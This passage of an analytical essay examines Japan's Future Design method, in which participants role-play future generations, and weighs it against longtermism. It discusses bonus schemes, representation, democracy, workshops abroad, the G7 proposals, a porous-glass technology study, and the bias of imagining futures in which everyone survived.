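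Suppose *γ* is 0.2 and a promised pound is worth 40p today. The ratio is one half, and the scheme can last. If the likelihood of abolition cuts that value to 10p, the ratio is two, so each generation needs a bonus twice as large as the last and the scheme soon becomes unaffordable. The Israeli and Hungarian offices each kept their powers for about five years, so members might doubt a promise due in 30 years. John suggests that the government should arrange to pay the bonuses even after a repeal. Meeting the condition does not guarantee good behaviour, since successive assemblies could reward one another whatever they did. John expects the norms of the office and the threat of repeal to prevent this, but no government has tried the scheme.

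This is the kind of mechanism design Saijo wants to go beyond, because it uses members' self-interest instead of trying to change it.

John thinks his scheme could make policymakers look a hundred to a thousand years ahead but is very unlikely to make them look a million years ahead. Future Design exercises have far shorter horizons, although Saijo's Future Design Research Center reasons on the same scale as the philosophers. It notes that mammal species last about a million years and that ours has existed for about 300,000, which makes humanity like a 30-year-old who could live to 100. *Future Design: A Pathway to Deep-Time Ethics?* (Sutoris, 2025) uses the term "shallow-time" for ethics that extends no further than a human lifespan. Most Future Design sessions are shallow by that definition, since someone who is 30 today can reasonably expect to see a year such as 2060. The difference in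 horizons matters less for goods such as a stable climate or scientific knowledge, which, as John points out, benefit both near and distant generations.

### Can someone have futurability without longtermism?

In Saijo's account, futurability "enables" the moral concern that longtermism requires, but people can have that concern without futurability. Someone can accept every step of MacAskill's argument and give money to prevent pandemics out of duty, without enjoying it. That person lacks futurability, which depends on finding happiness in the effort. The members of John's bonus scheme could even serve the distant future without accepting the argument or finding happiness in the effort.

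The reverse case, futurability without longtermism, is probably more common. A resident of Yahaba can take pleasure in helping the townspeople of 2060 without believing that the long-term future is a key moral priority, or having any view about the year 10,000. The definition of futurability includes no minimum distance into the future and no rule for how much weight to give large numbers of people.

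In practice, longtermism and Future Design each make up for a weakness in the other. A council will not raise water rates because of a moral argument that motivates nobody, and Future Design can help supply the motivation. But concern for future people does not help the council choose between repairing pipes for residents' grandchildren and reducing a small risk to everyone who might ever live. Longtermists have at least tried to answer that question, while Future Design mostly leaves it to the participants.

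### What longtermists said about the institute

Matt Lerner recommended the Kochi institute to donors in December 2021, in Founders Pledge's *Research Institute for Future Design*. Founders Pledge advises entrepreneurs on charitable giving, and according to the EA Forum's *Research Institute for Future Design*, the institute was one of two organisations it recommended for longtermist institutional reform. Lerner called it a "big bet". He thought the institute would justify its existence if it found a single insight into what makes people care about future generations that every other group working for the long-term future could use. He also argued that the institute was the only one of its kind, that it could spread concern for the long-term future in Japan when most such organisations were in English-speaking countries, and that it had a record of published research and a policy change in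 Yahaba. The institute hoped to hire two full-time researchers with new money.

The recommendation is for the research more than the method. Lerner called Future Design "quirky" and thought the institute's findings could be valuable even if the method proved impractical. Founders Pledge's *Longtermist institutional reform report* explains that research is among the safest things to fund because so little is known about which reforms work. It also warns that badly chosen grants can draw attention away from more effective groups.

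The recommendation was still on the Founders Pledge website in May 2026, but the case for it is out of date. Saijo has moved to Kyoto, where his own centre does similar work, so the Kochi institute is no longer the only group of its kind. Lerner also described the Yahaba exercise as an experiment that "resulted in" a policy change, a claim that is too strong without a comparison group.

Siméon Campos had worked with Saijo on a student project. His *Future Design: How To Include Future Generations in Today's Decision-Making?* (2022) recommended Future Design to students in effective altruism, a movement that looks for the most effective ways of doing good. He thought Future Design was tractable, because concern about climate change had already made people receptive, and easy to scale up, because every country has committees that could include a representative of future generations. He admitted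 that he had only skimmed a few of the research papers.

Campos's main complaint was that the movement concentrated on the environment. Longtermists worry more about existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. As Founders Pledge illustrates, a constant 0.1% chance of extinction each year would give humanity less than a 37% chance of surviving for 1,000 years. Campos feared that if people associated future generations only with the environment, longtermists would find it harder to interest them in pandemics or AI. This is partly a worry about who sets the agenda, and he noted that Future Design also deals with public debt. He did not mention that role-play cannot represent a future in which humanity has died out, because an imaginary resident of 2060 always lives in a society that survived.

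Campos also found the movement's leaders prone to overconfidence about bold claims. Finally, he argued that representatives who reason intuitively will choose familiar problems over unfamiliar ones. He suggested giving them courses first, as well-run citizens' assemblies do. That would help, but it would also give the people who choose the lecturers a good deal of influence over what the representatives ask for on behalf of future generations, and Campos said he hoped that effective altruists would shape the movement's priorities.

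### Speaking for people who cannot object

Future people cannot appoint a spokesman or correct one who misrepresents them. An essay from Edinburgh University Press (2024) distinguishes power from voice. Living people can design institutions that give future people more power, but they cannot give them a voice, because no information travels back from the future. We can easily predict that people in 2060 will need basic goods, but we cannot know what they will think of us. The objection also applies to commissioners and assemblies, but Future Design is especially exposed to it because a participant who says "we in 2060 are grateful" is guessing but sounds like a witness.

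Some political theorists reply that representation does not always need authorisation. Philosophy News describes one view on which a representative needs only the acceptance of a relevant audience, such as a court. By this standard, the imaginary residents of 2060 would represent the future as soon as a town council agreed to hear them as its representatives. The standard seems too weak, since a council could accept whoever told it what it wanted to hear. Another view bases representation on shared interests and might favour today's young people, whereas Saijo thinks older people often play the role better.

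In *Representing the Future*, Andre Santos Campos (2020) argues that nobody can politically represent future persons, but that a democracy can still take their interests into account. Future Design loses little if he is right. Yahaba's vote on specific proposals would have worked just as well if the town had called the sessions an aid to thinking rather than representation. The argument is a bigger problem for an upper house with a veto, which needs some right to overrule elected members. John's bonus scheme would partly solve this problem, since real people in 2060 would judge the assembly of 2030. But they could not undo its decisions, and the people of 2200 would still have no say.

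In 2020 the physicist Jess Riedel raised a more practical doubt, that John and MacAskill had paid too little attention to public-choice theory, which assumes that people in politics pursue their own advantage much as they do in markets. He asked what would stop short-term interests from capturing the new research bodies, what would make assembly members serve future people, and whether opponents would use posterity assessments to block projects for ordinary present-day reasons. Opponents already use environmental assessments this way, and those can at least be checked within a few years, unlike posterity assessments.

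John answered that lotteries, professional associations and frequent turnover would make capture harder. He found obstruction the hardest problem and suggested an independent research body could write the assessments. On motivation, he replied that nearly everyone already has some concern for future people and that the assembly would remove the obstacles to acting on it. The futures assembly therefore depends on something close to futurability, at least until John's bonuses are added. If that concern is weak, members chosen by lottery will have little interest in their task. Role-play might help strengthen their concern.

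Even willing members may not be competent. Schmidt and Barrett (2023), in *Longtermist Political Philosophy*, discuss the Condorcet jury theorem, which shows how a majority can be more likely to be right than its individual members. If each of 101 people independently has a 55% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 84% of the time. If each has a 45% chance, the majority will be right only about 16% of the time. Nobody knows whether ordinary citizens are above or below 50% on questions about the next thousand years. Schmidt and Barrett point out that experts may not be much better, which would be a reason to keep consulting a varied group.

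They also ask whether democratic equality favours future people or counts against them. If everyone whom a decision affects should have a say, future people seem to have a strong claim. But large policies change who meets whom and therefore who is born, so the people who later exist cannot easily complain that a policy made them worse off. Another test gives a say to those who are subject to a government's rule. The political theorist Ludvig Beckman argues that present governments do not rule future people, because future people can repeal any law they inherit. John replies that coercion and domination can reach across generations. Beckman's argument works well for tax law but badly for the extinction of a species or the melting of an ice sheet, which no parliament can reverse.

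Gregory and Maheshwari reject Schmidt and Barrett's hope of reconciling longtermism with democracy. In their view, institutions that seriously served the far future would have to be permanent, hard to reverse, run by experts, protected from voters and biased towards future people. A country could add all this and still hold elections, but its citizens could no longer change course. A reader replied that longtermists might want these features but don't need them, since a policy that a simple majority can repeal may still do good while it lasts. The reply works for John and MacAskill's three milder reforms, which are mostly advisory and which any parliament could abolish. Their proposed upper house is harder to defend, because unelected members could block laws indefinitely on behalf of people who cannot dismiss them.

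Future Design leaves everyone's vote unchanged and tries to change how people use it, so a majority remains free to ignore the future. Saijo adds that concern for future people may also benefit the present poor. In an experiment he cites, higher-status participants kept more for themselves when they divided income as members of the present generation, while participants in the role of imaginary future people divided the present generation's income almost equally. He takes this as a sign that the role makes people more generous to their contemporaries. But participants in that role had no share of the income, so the result may only show that people recommend equality more readily when their own money isn't at stake.

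## Use abroad and on long-term risks and new technology

Future Design has spread much further in Japan than abroad. The University of Osaka's *Future Design Practices* describes 33 examples from towns, ministries, companies and universities. Only two took place abroad, in Ho Chi Minh City and Hamburg. The list favours projects involving Osaka's own researchers, so it misses some foreign work.

Most of the examples are trials, in which an organisation holds a few workshops and researchers study the discussion. Fewer organisations have kept using the method or acted on the results. In 2019, 25 Kyoto City employees produced images of 2050, and the city included some of them in an administrative plan. Organo, a water engineering company, still uses the method to train staff and develop new business after three years of joint research with Osaka. According to Saijo, Kyushu University planned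 to teach it to all of its roughly 2,700 new students each year from autumn 2025. Yahaba is the best-known adopter, but it is less independent of researchers than Saijo's account suggests. He says the researchers withdrew in the 2023 fiscal year, but 21 town officials worked closely with Osaka's team that autumn to assess the urban master plan, and the town worked with the team again on tourism in 2025.

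National ministries have used Future Design more cautiously. In 2019 young staff at the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry used it to discuss reforms to their working practices. Saijo reports that the Ministry of Finance group, set up in 2023, has run workshops with local governments, companies, high schools and universities, and shares its materials on a public website. So far this work has consisted of promoting the method to others. Saijo does not credit the group with any change to the national budget or public debt, the ministry's long-term problem.

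### Workshops in Europe and a case for the United States

In the Netherlands, the facilitators Igor Verettas and Rick Koster adapted the method for two primary school systems in Alkmaar, a university association and a social entrepreneurship programme. Masters and Ramakrishnan report that nearly 400 people had taken part by 2024 and that many came away wanting to live differently, though this doesn't show that they went on to do so. The Scientific Council for Government Policy, which advises the Dutch government, also ran a pilot with eight people.

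The Hamburg workshops of 2026 gave participants some of the information that role-play lacks. Party politicians, campaigners, citizens' groups and city officials discussed how to protect a neighbourhood from heat, first as themselves and then as residents of 2050. The Climate Service Center Germany, a research institute, then used computer models to estimate how far their proposals would reduce heat stress and emissions. Participants saw the results before making their recommendations, so they could learn whether a measure they favoured would have little effect. The University of Osaka does not report any decision by the city in response.

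The philosopher Roman Krznaric helped introduce Future Design to English-speaking readers in his book *The Good Ancestor* (2020). Saijo now cites the book when he defines Future Design as creating a society for which future generations will be grateful.

In their paper for the School of International Futures, an organisation that promotes long-term thinking in government, Masters and Ramakrishnan argue for adopting Future Design in the United States. They would start with local planning, where officials, developers and residents already meet for intensive design sessions lasting several days. Imaginary future generations would join at the brainstorming stage, because role-play is better at producing ideas than at reviewing finished plans. Masters and Ramakrishnan also suggest including imaginary future generations in citizens' assemblies, legislatures and decisions about technology. They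 describe the benefits as "field-tested", but most of that testing took place in Japan, and taking the role made no difference to participants' choices in Dhaka. American towns would need their own comparison groups, and Masters and Ramakrishnan ask universities to run experiments.

### Asking the G7 to speak from 2050

In April 2022, Saijo and four co-authors proposed that the G7 leaders try Future Design at their summit at Schloss Elmau in Germany. The leaders would imagine themselves in 2050 and advise the leaders of 2022. If they were unwilling, other participants from each country could do it instead. The proposal was for only a few sessions and included an outline of one on humanitarian crises. Think 7, a group of think tanks that advises the G7, adopted the proposal, but the leaders did not.

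Saijo and five other researchers tried again before the 2023 G7 summit in Hiroshima. *Proposals for the G7 Hiroshima Summit based on Future Design* (Nakagawa, Kobayashi et al., 2023) describes two sessions in which four of them did the exercise. They began with Past Design, reading newspaper summaries of the declarations from the 1993 G7 summit in Tokyo. After discussing the wars in Yugoslavia, Somalia and Rwanda, they advised the leaders of 1993 to gather "a little more political will". They then spoke as people of 2053 and drew up five topics for the 2023 leaders, including an agreed exit strategy for sanctions on Russia and Chinese participation in nuclear arms control.

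Four researchers in Japan held the discussion partly to find out whether the method would work for G7 leaders. It could not show that, because the researchers had no voters to answer to and no rival national interests to reconcile, which are the obstacles Saijo hopes the method will overcome. In November 2025 he wrote that world leaders had still not held such a discussion.

### Porous glass in 2040

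Engineers at Osaka University have used Future Design to assess new technology. *Assessing future potentiality of technologies from the perspective of “imaginary future generations”* (Hara, Miura and colleagues, 2024) examines a porous glass made from waste. Producers grind up waste glass, treat it with very hot water or steam until it absorbs water, and reheat it so that the escaping water leaves pores. The glass works as a filter or insulation and can be recycled repeatedly, but the grinding and heating take a lot of energy. Hara says in Osaka University's *Using ‘time travel’ to think about technology* (2024) that the team chose it for this trade-off between present drawbacks and future benefits.

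The participants were 18 students and five faculty members, all from one materials-science division. They formed four groups and met four times in October and November 2020, for about three hours each time. In the first session they discussed the technology's prospects in 2040 from their present-day perspective. In the second they reviewed a recycling project in Hyogo that had used the technology from 2006, and worked out how its planners could have done better. In the last two sessions they imagined themselves as students and researchers living in 2040, and ended by giving advice to people in 2020.

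After each session, participants rated from 1 to 5 how important seven criteria were for judging the technology: recycling, environmental impact, effective energy use, the cost of introducing the technology, the resources and energy needed to introduce it, social acceptability and technological innovation. They did not rate how feasible or promising the glass was. Hara says in the press release that participants "perceived the feasibility of this technology differently" in the future role, but that can only refer to the futures they described.

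| Group | Its 2040, in the future role | More important than in session 1 | Less important |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Renewable energy is common, but the technology has little appeal | Innovation | Recycling, environmental impact, energy use |
| B | Global emissions are still rising | Environmental impact, energy use | Cost, innovation |
| C | All waste becomes raw material | Recycling, energy use | Cost, innovation |
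| D | Clean energy is abundant | Cost, resources needed, social acceptability | Energy use, innovation |

Hara and colleagues conclude that the future role changes how people value a technology and could redirect research. The ratings did change, and they largely follow from the worlds the groups imagined. Group D gave less weight to energy use because its 2040 had plenty of clean energy. That is sensible if that energy becomes available, but it removes the main objection to the glass by assumption. A funding body that followed this advice would be relying on a guess about 2040. Group A gave innovation more weight and the other three groups gave it less, so they cannot all have moved closer to what will be needed in 2040.

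No comparison group held four sessions without the role, so some of the change may come from the six hours of discussion before participants took it on. In the session on the past, Group D had already identified better glass-grinding and clean energy as important. Hara and colleagues attribute three new criteria that the groups proposed, such as saving labour, to the role. But Group B had proposed a new criterion, comparison with other technologies, while still speaking as the present generation.

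The instructions may also have influenced the answers. Organisers told participants to imagine that they were "eagerly involved" in research towards a sustainable society, and to stay in role while completing the last two questionnaires. A high score for recycling may therefore reflect the role they were playing. The groups were also so small that if one person changed a rating by two points, the average would move by at least a third of a point.

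A changed rating is good evidence that participants are paying attention to different things, which can be useful when a research team has stopped questioning its assumptions, but it is not evidence of better judgement. To test whether their judgement has improved, researchers could ask groups with and without the role to predict a technology's progress over the next five years, then compare the accuracy of their predictions.

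*Designing research and development strategies for sustainable supply systems of rare metals* (Hara, Arai and Liao, 2025) applies the method to metals used in products such as batteries and electric motors. In 2022, staff and students from the same division imagined future supply and demand and discussed what research these would require. According to the University of Osaka's summary, the role could offer insights into new directions for innovation. Mining companies or people who live near mines might imagine a different future.

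### The Haber-Bosch process

Saijo argues that future generations should be brought into research because science, like markets and democracy, does not protect them on its own. Researchers, he says, mostly pursue what interests them. His example is the industrial process that the German chemists Fritz Haber and Carl Bosch developed in the early twentieth century to turn nitrogen from the air into ammonia, the basis of artificial fertiliser. The process prevented widespread famine and supported unprecedented population growth. It has also been used to make explosives for almost every major conflict from the First World War onwards, and it has disrupted the natural nitrogen cycle across the world.

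In 1932 Bosch said he had often wondered whether it would have been better if the process had failed, since the war might have ended sooner. He then dismissed the question as useless because, he said, nobody can stop scientific progress. Future Design depends on his being at least partly wrong, because researchers can use advice from people imagining themselves in 2050 only if they can change direction.

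The example supports Saijo less on what the advice would have been. A chemist in 1910 who imagined living in 1960 might have foreseen both fertiliser and explosives, but probably not the damage to the nitrogen cycle. Even with perfect foresight, the chemist would have had to weigh the wars and pollution against the famines the process prevented. Greater concern for future people would not have settled that question, because the invention would both help and harm them.

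### AI and biosecurity

Campos suggested in 2022 that students use Future Design for projects on AI safety and biosecurity (the prevention of dangerous disease outbreaks). He proposed an experiment that would tell some participants, but not a control group, how likely and how damaging pandemics are, to see whether this changes how much they want their government to spend on prevention. He also suggested a film in which people of the future have lived through a pandemic far worse than COVID-19 and regret that people in the 2020s did so little.

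None of the 33 projects on Osaka's list is about AI safety or biosecurity, but the list is a selection, so such projects may exist elsewhere. The closest are a 2024 workshop on the role of digital technology in society and a series of sessions on drug research at the pharmaceutical company Nippon Shinyaku. Of the 18 public-policy projects, 12 are mainly about climate, energy or the environment, which fits Campos's complaint about the movement's focus.

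The porous-glass study shows how easily participants can carry present worries into the future. They met during the first year of the COVID-19 pandemic, and Group B, speaking from 2040, described a world where social distancing had become normal. The paper's summaries of the four imagined futures include steel production on the Moon but not conversational AI, which millions of people were using within three years. Participants asked to look for threats would probably have named another coronavirus before AI.

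Campos recommended expert briefings, which could correct some of this. They would help less where experts disagree, as they do about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe, because a single briefing could make one contested forecast seem certain. Presenting several contrasting futures would show the disagreement. The method allows this, since a project in the city of Suita in 2016 and 2017 produced four visions of 2050.

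It is harder to brief people on future values. The European Commission's EU Policy Lab encountered this problem in a related experiment, in which participants questioned future people instead of playing them as in Future Design. *Many futures, many voices* (2026) describes how participants examined backpacks supposedly left behind by four young citizens of 2040, then talked to AI versions of the owners. When organisers asked which policies would support these citizens, participants replied that it was difficult to make policy for people whose values they did not know. Some found the AI characters' answers too specific, and the unexplained objects led to richer discussion.

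Participants in Future Design have to imagine what future people will value, and will mostly draw on their own values. This matters more for AI than for water pipes, because the people of 2060 may disagree with us about which decisions machines should make.

### Futures in which everyone survived

Some Future Design exercises are set in a future where the worst dangers have passed. Under the 2022 proposal, G7 leaders would imagine a 2050 in which people around the world live happily. The Hiroshima version was set in 2053, in a "cooperative international community" after the war in Ukraine. Imagining a good future can help a group that is stuck on present disputes. But nuclear arms control was one of the Hiroshima topics, and a leader speaking from a peaceful 2053 takes for granted that no nuclear war destroyed the world.

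Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pandemic kills everyone before 2060, and that expensive precautions would halve that chance. To an imaginary resident of 2060, the precautions would seem like a large expense to prevent a disaster that never happened, even though they raised humanity's chance of surviving until then from 90% to 95%.

Organisers can reduce this bias by including bad futures. Survivors of a severe pandemic could speak from 2060, much as in Campos's proposed film, and say what they wish people had done. Past Design could also help. Participants could look back at the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, when the world came close to nuclear war, and see that avoiding war then does not prove the risk was small.

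Neither approach fully works for extinction risks. A group could write a future history that ends with extinction in 2041, but participants would then have no future people to role-play, so the exercise would become ordinary scenario planning. The accountability mechanism is also limited, because nobody would be left to read the record of a decision that led to extinction.
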